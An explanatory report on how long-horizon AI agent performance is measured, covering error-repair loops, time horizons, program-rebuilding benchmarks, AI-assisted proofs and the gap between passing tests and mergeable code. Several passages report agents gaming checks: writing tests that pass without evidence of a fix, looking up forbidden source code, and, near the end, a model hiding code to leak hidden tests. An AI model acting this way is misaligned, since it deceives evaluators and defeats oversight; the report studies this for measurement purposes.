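*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used such error correction to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves, without an error. The system generated at least three answers for every move and chose among them by voting. The puzzle is unusually favorable because it divides into tiny moves that each have a definite right answer.

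The formula assumes that repairs are quick and introduce no new errors. Ten five-minute repairs take less than an hour, but ten repairs that each require a day-long experiment take ten days. If every second repair introduced a new error, the agent would have to fix about twenty errors instead of ten.

The calculation also assumes independence, which is unrealistic. Some tasks are easier for an agent than others. If the agent made no errors on half of its tasks and had a 4% error rate on the rest, the average would still be 2%, but it would finish about half of its tasks without repairs. The 0.004% figure is therefore too pessimistic for a realistic mixture of tasks. The 90% figure may be too optimistic, because the same misunderstanding can spoil both the work and the check. An agent that misreads a date format may write tests based on the same misreading, and rerunning those tests will not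 expose the error.

Error rates can also rise with the length of the job. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments on two openly available models, in which a model was given the same problem in a shorter and a longer version. Doubling the number of steps made the model less accurate even on the early steps that both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to account for the largest part of the effect.

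METR's curves alone don't show how well agents recover from mistakes. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The 50% horizon would then be a half-life, and the 80% horizon would be about a third as long. In METR's 2025 data, the 80% horizons were shorter than that, at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons. Ord later concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, as one might expect if agents recovered from their early mistakes. But Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Researchers need to examine what agents do during the runs to tell the two explanations apart.

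In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read 95 failed runs by teams of agents in full and record where each run first went wrong. Most of the runs involved answering research questions. The decisive error typically came early, about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover. It does suggest that having evidence of an error somewhere in the record is not enough to make agents correct it. A failing test is harder to overlook, since the agent can rerun it until it passes.

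### Who can check the task

Greenblatt orders tasks by who can check them. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of task | Help in training | Help during the work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI can check it quickly and cheaply | yes | yes | Make a new program behave exactly like an old one |
| Only the developer can readily check it | yes | little | Answer a question when the developer has the only answer key |
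| Hard for anyone to check | little | little | Choose the most promising research project |

Greenblatt's impression is that performance drops much more between the top two rows than between the bottom two. If checkers helped mainly through training, one would expect the larger drop between the bottom two, because developers can train on both of the top rows. This suggests that checking and repairing work during the task matters more. However, Greenblatt offers no measurements to support this impression, and real tasks don't divide so neatly. *VeriHarness (2026)* notes that tests and proof checkers can give direct feedback on code and mathematics even without a reference answer, while reports and spreadsheets take substantial work to assess.

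In March 2026, Greenblatt personally estimated a 50% horizon of a month to several years for software in the top row that needs few new ideas. Greenblatt thought better scaffolds might also raise scores on METR's suite, but attributed most of the roughly twentyfold gap to that suite's tasks being harder to check and to improve step by step.

Greenblatt's post forecast that at the end of 2026 the horizon would be years to decades at 50% success, but only hours or days at 90%. Repeated repair cannot explain such a large gap if it helps every task equally, but Greenblatt notes that the 50% figure mostly reflects differences between tasks. An agent can reach 50% by doing very well on the projects that suit repeated repair and failing the others. To reach 90%, it also has to complete most of the projects with incomplete tests or a difficult design decision, where more rounds of repair may not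 help.

Greenblatt also expects horizons on these tasks to grow faster than exponentially, which is part of the post's case for shorter forecasts. An agent that noticed and fixed every mistake would have no limit on task length. In the formula, raising the share of fixed errors from 98% to 99% doubles the manageable length, and raising it to 99.5% doubles the length again. Whether horizons grow this fast depends on how hard the last errors are to find, which the formula does not show.

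A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of the Redwood Research post questions what the month-to-years figure means. The reader proposes asking how long each person would need to stay on the project if an unlimited supply of people could take turns. To rebuild an existing program, a newcomer can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, fix that one thing and leave. People who each stayed only a few days might finish the project this way, so by this measure the horizon might be a few days.

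Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought a horizon of a few days was reasonably likely under that definition. But Greenblatt replied that agents with even a one-week horizon of this kind could greatly speed up AI research if developers could divide the research in the same way. The objection is close to METR's rule that a thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task. It makes the agents' work weaker evidence that an agent could manage a year-long project that nobody can divide, though it doesn't reduce the amount of work they completed.

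### Where the loop fails

Slow or expensive checks limit the number of repairs an agent can make. An agent can run a one-minute test more than a thousand times a day, but it can complete only two twelve-hour training runs. This is why Greenblatt does not count much of the work of speeding up large training runs as easily checkable, even though the result is a number. Carlini found that agents would spend hours running tests instead of making progress, and added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, and the samples differed between agents so that together they still covered all the files.

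Weak tests are harder to notice because the agent sees a pass. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) give the example of a date-formatting program that mishandles regional formats. An agent changes the code and writes a test that checks whether the output is text. The test passes, but it would have passed before the change too. To find out how common this is, Xu and Wu reran agents' checks on the original faulty code and on the developers' repair. Of the passing checks they could compare, 46% gave no evidence that the agent had fixed the bug. In about 24% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted its work with no better evidence than checks of this kind.

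Telling agents when a test also passed on the faulty code reduced submissions with such tests by 7.8 percentage points compared with a general reminder. It did not detectably increase the number of successful repairs, so better test evidence does not necessarily lead to more repairs.

Writing more tests is not a reliable remedy either. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, told four models to write more or fewer test files while fixing reported bugs. The number of solved problems changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for only 2.4% of the problems and still solved 72%, close to the best model's 74%. These were fairly contained repairs in projects that already had human-written tests, and an agent building a large program from scratch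 probably depends more on the tests it writes. *SWE Atlas (2026)*, a benchmark that includes writing tests, found that better models wrote fewer tests but aimed them more precisely at the gaps. Even good tests can pass bad work if they don't check something the user cares about.

The loop also depends on improving a design piece by piece. Carlini's agents made steady progress while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could work on a different one. When they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler for the rest. If the kernel then worked, the problem was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test program switched some of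 those files to GCC and tried again. This let the agents fix different bugs in parallel, but Carlini had thought of dividing the problem that way.

Some problems cannot be divided into smaller ones. One part of the compiler had to produce startup code that fitted within 32 kilobytes, and the agents' version produced over 60 kilobytes. The agents could measure the failure precisely but never found a small enough design, and their compiler relied on GCC for that part. Greenblatt expects similar trouble with algorithm-heavy software and with systems that run many processes at once, because their parts depend heavily on one another. Erdil and colleagues also mention "trapdoor decisions" during development. If an early choice of data format makes a later feature impossible, every test may pass for months before one fails, and fixing the problem may then require rewriting most of the program.

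## The largest tasks completed: rebuilt programs and machine-checked proofs

The largest software projects that agents have finished alone are copies of existing programs. The original program makes an unusually good checker because an agent can run it on any input and compare its output with the copy's. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, released in June 2026, is a benchmark of such projects. Epoch developed it with METR, which also supported the work with a grant. David Rein, who co-wrote the time-horizon paper, is one of its three authors.

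### Rebuilding programs without the source code

MirrorCode has 25 target command-line programs, including Unix utilities, language interpreters and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. For each target, the agent has to write a new program whose output exactly matches the original's, including the error messages. It can run the original but not read its code, and it gets the documentation and some example tests. It has no internet access and can't use other people's code libraries.

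Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI took some from the original program's own test suite and from real data, and produced others with the help of language models. The agent can score its code on the visible tests any number of times. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. Scoring runs on a separate system that doesn't have the original program, so the agent's version can't secretly call it. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. Epoch AI also ran agents with explicit instructions to cheat, and none succeeded against the current scaffold.

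Epoch AI's main example is gotree, a toolkit for handling evolutionary trees, with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or roughly 80 to 680 working hours. Even 80 hours is well above the 30 hours of the longest task in METR's January 2026 suite. But the range is estimated, not measured, and its upper end is more than eight times its lower end.

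The word "rebuilt" also needs a qualification. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for editing dates, so they count as failures under the benchmark's own rule. Epoch AI calls the result near-perfect, which seems fair, but saying that an AI "completed" gotree applies a slightly looser standard than the official score does.

Epoch AI announced the benchmark in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at 56%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and completed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

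Results varied widely around the average. Every model reliably rebuilt the smallest programs. Clark, in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's paper as reporting at least one perfect run on 17 of the 25 programs and a run above 99% on four more. No run reached 99% on the other four. The hardest was ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and agents also struggled with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

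Accounts of the largest programs conflict. The Decoder reports that no model solved any of them. The paper, as Clark quotes it, says models successfully rebuilt large programs, including pkl, a configuration language of 61,000 lines. The paper is the more authoritative source, but it also counts gotree as a success, so "successfully" may include runs that narrowly missed a perfect score.

Epoch AI illustrates the size of its budgets with one attempt at one of the largest tasks, which ran for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. The run is evidence that an agent can keep working for that long, but not that it can finish a task of that size.

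Epoch AI's current leaderboard drops the small programs and keeps 15 medium and large ones. Agents must rebuild each in two programming languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. They get three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The June paper used all 25 programs, allowed 1 billion tokens except on large programs, and set no time limit. The 19-day run would exceed the leaderboard's limit. Leaderboard scores therefore can't be compared with the 56%. Dropping the small, easy programs pushes scores down, while the larger token budget for medium ones may push them up.

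The developers' main caveat is contamination, because the target programs are open source and their code was probably in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorization and found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of it and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them.

### Why a second benchmark recorded no successes

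Seven weeks before the MirrorCode announcement, a group mostly at Meta published a closely similar test on which models did far worse. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026; senior author Ofir Press) gave nine models 200 programs to rebuild, and no model fully solved any of them. The best was again Claude Opus 4.7, which passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

| | MirrorCode, June 2026 | ProgramBench, May 2026 |
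|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| What the agent gets | documentation, the original to run, visible tests | documentation, the original to run |
| Hidden tests | about 34% | all, with a median of 770 per program |
| Passing rule | every test | every test |
| Limits per attempt | 1 billion tokens for most programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Cost for Claude Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 on average |
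| Solved by Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |

Program size does not explain the gap. The median program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines, about half the size of gotree, and the smallest has 212. The benchmark also includes some very large programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg, and its largest has 2.7 million lines. The nine models failed even the 28 tasks listed as easy in *SpecFirst* (2026), which tests a different workflow on the same benchmark. It lists another 143 tasks as medium and 29 as hard.

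MirrorCode and ProgramBench both require a rebuilt program to pass every test, but this rule is harder to meet when all the tests are hidden. Suppose a program has a 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the chances are independent. It then passes all of them with probability 0.99^770, or about 0.04%. At 99.9% per test, the probability is 46%. The actual odds are better because failures cluster, since one bug can break fifty tests. Still, the last few rare cases decide whether a task counts as solved. MirrorCode's visible tests expose many of those cases, while in ProgramBench the agent has to think of them itself and try them on the original program.

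The effect of spending is harder to assess. The gotree run cost 66 times as much as Opus 4.7's average ProgramBench attempt. Yang and colleagues argue that their limits did not hold the models back, because agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. That is good evidence that a later deadline alone would have changed little, but it doesn't show that the agents had done all they could. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 calls per task and wrote nearly all of its code in a single turn, and in 39.5% of its runs it never modified an existing file.

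The scaffold probably matters here. Yang and colleagues chose a minimal one so that differences between scaffolds wouldn't affect their comparison of models. MirrorCode's scaffold is also simple, but its scoring tool can show an agent that 300 tests still fail, and the scaffold compresses the record of earlier work so that a run can continue after the model's working memory would have filled up. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt reports that agents tend to consider themselves done before making serious attempts at improvement, which a list of failing tests counteracts. Greenblatt's impression is that scaffolding becomes important once a task would fill at least a third of a model's working memory, and that very basic scaffolds are not enough for the largest tasks.

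The 0% most likely reflects what the models did with little feedback and little persistence, and the 56% what one of them could do with more of both. Neither group varied one condition at a time, and they used different programs, so nobody yet knows how much each condition contributed.

By May 12, six days after the date on the ProgramBench paper, Lieret (2026) announced the first complete solution in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*. GPT-5.5 solved the task at two reasoning-effort settings, writing in C at one and Python at the other. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a later 50-task version with more controls against duplicate tests, faulty environments and unfair requirements.

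*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts and sent others to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. This happened with every ProgramBench prompt. A score published under Fable 5's name could therefore have come largely from Opus 4.8, so later scores need to be checked for which model produced them.

Yang and colleagues also tested agents with internet access. They told the models that cheating was forbidden, then had nine AI judges read each run. For the three strongest of the four models tested, most of the judges flagged cheating on 20 to 36% of tasks, usually because the agent had looked up the original source code. The judges disagreed on about half of the tasks, so these rates are rough, but they are high enough to justify cutting off internet access, as both benchmarks do.

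Without the connection, a model can still use what it learned in training. To make recall less useful, Yang and colleagues required agents to write in a different language from the original. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 dropped noticeably, but those of all three GPT models rose by 4.2%, so the test doesn't establish how much the models remembered. Yang and colleagues note that their method for building tasks can also produce training data, and Vetto recommends such tasks for reinforcement learning. If developers follow that advice, models will have practiced the format, and higher scores will be weaker evidence about other kinds of large project.

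### Larger projects with some human help

Nicholas Carlini's C compiler is several times larger than gotree. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, chose the task to find the limits of the company's models. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on a shared codebase. They wrote 100,000 lines, by Carlini's count, over nearly 2,000 sessions that cost about $20,000.

Much of the judging was based on compiling real programs. The compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three types of processor, as well as the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis. These are demanding checks because each program contains a lot of code written without this compiler in mind, but they are still only a sample of existing C programs. Carlini was also unable to fix some of the compiler's limitations, including missing startup code, for which it relies on GCC.

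InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is right to include "almost". The agents worked without supervision from one session to the next, but Carlini designed the scaffold, the tests and the feedback. When all the agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he devised the comparison with GCC that let them continue. A person who improves the checker in response to failures is helping with the task, even without touching the code, so the narrow claim should mention this help along with the $20,000 cost.

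Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code. As Willison (2026) summarizes in *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner was generally impressed. He saw the project as automating implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important, and he expected rewriting and translating existing software to become work for AI. That fits the other evidence in this section. C is thoroughly documented and has several well-known compilers, so the agents had to build something difficult, but its overall design was already familiar.

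Greenblatt's two software projects, chosen mainly to learn what agents could do, were larger still. Besides the reminders during the runs, the agents had an hour or two's worth of written guidance, some of it reused from other tasks. In one project, the agents matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects but fell short in others, with bugs and missing features. In the other, Greenblatt expected the result to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. Code quality was low in both projects.

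The runs produced an estimated 3 to 12 months of useful work on projects that would take people 3 to 30 person-years, or between 1% and a third of the whole. They made a great deal of progress on very large tasks but did not finish them, so they are not autonomous successes in the sense of a completed task. Greenblatt estimated the value of the work without a fixed pass mark, and outsiders can't repeat the assessment because Greenblatt's account omits the projects' names and the cost.

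Greenblatt found that runs with different prompts and scaffold settings gave surprisingly similar results, as long as the scaffold was reasonably capable. Greenblatt also expected the agents to do much better if a person spent 15 minutes a day giving them tips, because the agents often made mistakes that were obvious to someone who barely knew the project.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A test suite only samples a program's behavior, so a program for adding numbers could pass a thousand tests and fail on the next pair. A formal proof covers every case. Its author writes the theorem and the argument in a language such as Lean, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended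 and that the proof uses no extra assumptions, but they don't need to read the argument to do so.

The most famous example involves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt a proof. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis places them, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier.

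About three months later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent checks, though no one could have read it in that time. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both the proof and a 76,000-line version.

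The proof is certain, but Claude did not produce it autonomously. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." An expert therefore directed at least part of the work, and checking the proof in Lean doesn't measure how much the result depended on that direction. The August attempt began with little more than a request and did not reach its goal. Alpöge's guidance may explain the difference, but the model may also have improved between the two attempts.

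Anthropic's other result of that autumn comes closer to full autonomy. It concerns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. The input is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables. Each condition involves at most three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true," and the question is whether some assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. Faster methods were known, but their step counts still grew like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that no method could avoid this exponential growth.

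Refuting the hypothesis requires an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, such as one proportional to the square root of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents such an algorithm and states that an internal Claude model found its core on October 16 with no human input. OpenAI released a separate AI-generated refutation on October 26, together with a machine-checked Lean proof. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The hypothesis is therefore false whether or not Anthropic's account of its own run is accurate.

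Finding the core algorithm without human input does not by itself refute the hypothesis. Someone also has to pick the problem, prove that the algorithm works and write up the result, and it is unclear from the statement about human input who did those things. For both of Anthropic's proofs, the entry for resources has to stay blank until the company's spending on the search is known, because a result from a single cheap run would support a very different claim from one that took ten thousand expensive runs.

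### Whether the tasks need new ideas

Greenblatt's estimate of very long time horizons applied only to software tasks that need few new ideas, and one of Greenblatt's trials shows why. The agents had to improve a piece of AI research engineering that people had already optimized well. The result was easy to check, as in the software projects, but the agents made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

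The proofs show that the qualifier is not a limit on what AI can do, though one could have read it that way in March 2026. Experts had worked on these problems for decades, so solving them took more than patience with routine steps. The 3-SAT algorithm is the clearer of the two counterexamples because a model found the central idea alone, whereas some of the ideas in the Riemann proof may be Alpöge's. An earlier sign came in July, when Alpöge announced that Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 problem about when polynomial equations can be reversed. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the result had passed verification by the next morning.

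The qualifier is still useful as a statement about success rates. Proofs of famous conjectures get reported, but failed attempts usually don't. The August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis became known mainly because it produced something else of value. These results show that p is above zero for tasks that need new ideas, but without a count of the problems that companies tried, they don't show whether it is 50% or one in a thousand. Greenblatt's horizon figures are success rates, and the proofs don't show that agents now do as well on inventive tasks as on rebuilding software.

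Mathematics may also be unusually well suited to an agent that has many ideas but judges them poorly. A wrong lemma in Lean fails as soon as the checker reaches it, and checking takes very little compute, so the agent can discard a thousand bad approaches to find one that works. Testing an idea for training a better model may take days of computing. The proofs are therefore stronger evidence about other problems with fast and complete checks than about invention in general.

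These successes also can't be placed on METR's chart, which needs human completion times, because nobody had completed these tasks. The 167 years between the Riemann hypothesis and its proof are a poor substitute, because few people worked on the problem for most of that time, and those who did built on one another's results. The claim therefore has to name the problem instead of giving L.

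## What passing the tests leaves out

Software that passes its tests may still need hours of work before anyone wants to use it, unlike a proof that a proof checker has accepted. Suppose the agent that repaired the delivery-date program had passed all forty tests by copying the leap-year rule into three files. The program would give the right dates, but the next person to change the rule would have to find all three copies.

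In most shared software projects, a contributor submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) either merges it or asks for revisions. The maintainer decides by holistic review, judging whether the work is good enough to use. Maintainers check whether the code works, whether other people can read it, whether it comes with documentation and tests of its own, and whether it fits the rest of the project. Some requirements go unstated. For example, someone who reports a bug in one function usually wants it fixed wherever else it occurs. Other requirements, such as the clarity of an explanation, are hard to write an ordinary test for, because a test needs a definite input and a definite right answer.

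### Eighteen tasks reviewed by hand

In August 2025, METR compared the two ways of judging on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The tasks came from a trial in which AI tools had slowed experienced developers down. Maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours, and had also written tests. METR gave the tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, without showing it the tests.

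The agent passed the original tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none could go into the project as it stood.

| Problem | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
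| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The problems were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed, except in the first row. Passing was therefore evidence that the code worked, but it gave little information about the other problems.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the original work took, so a passing submission could still have saved a developer a good deal of time. However, METR calls these estimates very rough, and they exclude the time spent finding the faults.

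The study is too small to show that maintainers would reject every passing submission. If they accepted half of them, four rejections in a row would still happen one time in sixteen. METR's own staff judged the submissions, and both projects have higher standards than much ordinary software. The model had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

### What maintainers do with passing patches

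METR's next study was larger and used the best-known test of coding agents. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from issues (bug reports or requests) that people had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two kinds of hidden tests then grade the patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The others pass both before and after the original fix, and catch patches that break something else. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen 1,699 of the problems for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

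For the study it published in March, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three of these projects. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the 500 problems. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote these patches, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without knowing which patches were human.

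The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them at the time. METR treats these rejections as noise in the review process and divides every acceptance rate by 0.68 to adjust for it. The published figures imply that the five models passed the tests on about 56% of problems and would have had about 21% merged. Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives 31%, so even after the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down nearly half of the passing patches. METR estimates the gap between the pass rate and the merge rate at 24 percentage points after the adjustment and 35 before it.

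The adjustment may slightly favor the human patches. A maintainer might recognize an old human patch, and its author had usually revised it after reviewers commented, whereas the agents got one attempt. But METR also helped the agents by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the one fault it had found in every passing submission in 2025. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but neither looks large enough to explain the whole gap.

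Many rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, but maintainers also found that some patches that had passed the tests did not resolve the issue or broke other code. The original human fixes were also small, changing about 17 lines on average compared with over 500 in the 2025 study, so agents had comparatively few chances to make mistakes.

METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing, with the acceptance rate rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence for or against a growing gap.

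### Later models on stricter criteria

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a forum discussion of the results, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, one commenter objects that quality jumped with the later Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The closest thing to a replication with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent and so has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

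*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the criteria they would expect a solution to meet. Some criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge code that missed them. A solution that misses any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other solution's score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Programs check some criteria, and a language model grades others, such as readability. This is a compromise between automatic scoring and holistic review, because the maintainers set the standard in advance but don't read each solution.

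One task is to send every warning in a program through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes the function to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will reach the file. The patch therefore failed a blocking criterion. Other maintainers might have accepted it with a comment, and the 68% acceptance rate for human patches suggests that such disagreements are common.

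In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score, at 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October with larger tasks and more blocking criteria, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 45.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. The same two models scored 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. Minor faults lower a score without blocking a merge, so the share of mergeable solutions is at least as high as the score and could be much higher. Current models clearly produce mergeable work much more often than METR's 2025 agent did, but they are still far from doing so every time.

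### How a checker errs

A checker can pass work that users would reject, and it can fail work that they would accept. Let q be the share of submissions that users would accept, a the share of those that pass the checker, and f the share of the unacceptable ones that pass. The measured success rate is then

pass rate = a · q + f · (1 − q).

Suppose users would accept 30% of an agent's work, and the checker passes 90% of the acceptable work and 40% of the rest. The pass rate is 0.27 + 0.28, or 55%. About half of the passes are unacceptable, while 3% of all submissions are good work that failed. These numbers are invented, but they come close to METR's result for SWE-bench. If a stricter checker passed 60% of the acceptable work and 5% of the rest, the same agent's pass rate would be 21.5%, and the benchmark would understate its ability.

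The tests in SWE-bench Verified often reject correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one fix to the code-analysis tool pylint introduced a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered things the description left out. One sympy problem describes a single bug, but the original fix corrected three, and the tests check all three.

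The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, on which a strong model kept failing and where unfair tests are bound to be concentrated. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still more than the 5 to 10% Epoch AI had estimated earlier. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure almost no further improvement.

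Some models passed unfair tests anyway, apparently from memory. One problem in the web framework Django requires a parameter named edit_only, which the problem description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes a remark that this parameter may have appeared around Django 4.1. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A model that has seen the answer can pass such problems even when a capable newcomer would fail.

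METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongful failures than OpenAI's audit did. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and judged that the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. The two results are compatible because the samples differed. METR's included failures by older models, and many of those patches were probably wrong. OpenAI audited problems that o3 had repeatedly failed, which excluded most of the problems with fair tests.

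OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Human reviewers flagged 34.1% of the tasks as broken, and AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, flagged 27.4%. If either figure is right, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8 to 14% of the benchmark. This is partly because some tests were too lenient, and the human reviewers found that the main problem with 9.4% of the tasks was that their tests could pass an incomplete fix. The first audit was unlikely to find many of these tasks because it looked only at problems that o3 often failed.

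Newer benchmarks try to prevent both errors. *SWE-sweep* (2026) uses language models to screen out problems whose tests are too specific, such as tests that require the exact wording of an error message. FrontierCode instead has a language model adapt the tests to each solution's function names and wording. It also checks that an agent's own tests are meaningful by running them on the old, faulty code, where they should fail.

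Reviewers also make mistakes, particularly when a claim is hard to check by reading. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and 9 had no significant effect or made things worse. A speed test would have shown this better than holistic review did, so judging carefully whether work is finished often requires both.

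### When the agent exploits the checker

Lenient tests can pass bad work by accident, and an agent may also look for a way around them. In training, a trick earns the same reward as a real solution unless someone catches the trick. METR counts a run as cheating when the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

Manual review of suspicious runs was the most important part of METR's June 2026 time-horizon measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) evaluated the model before its release and detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same scaffold. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted concealed source code that stated the expected answer.

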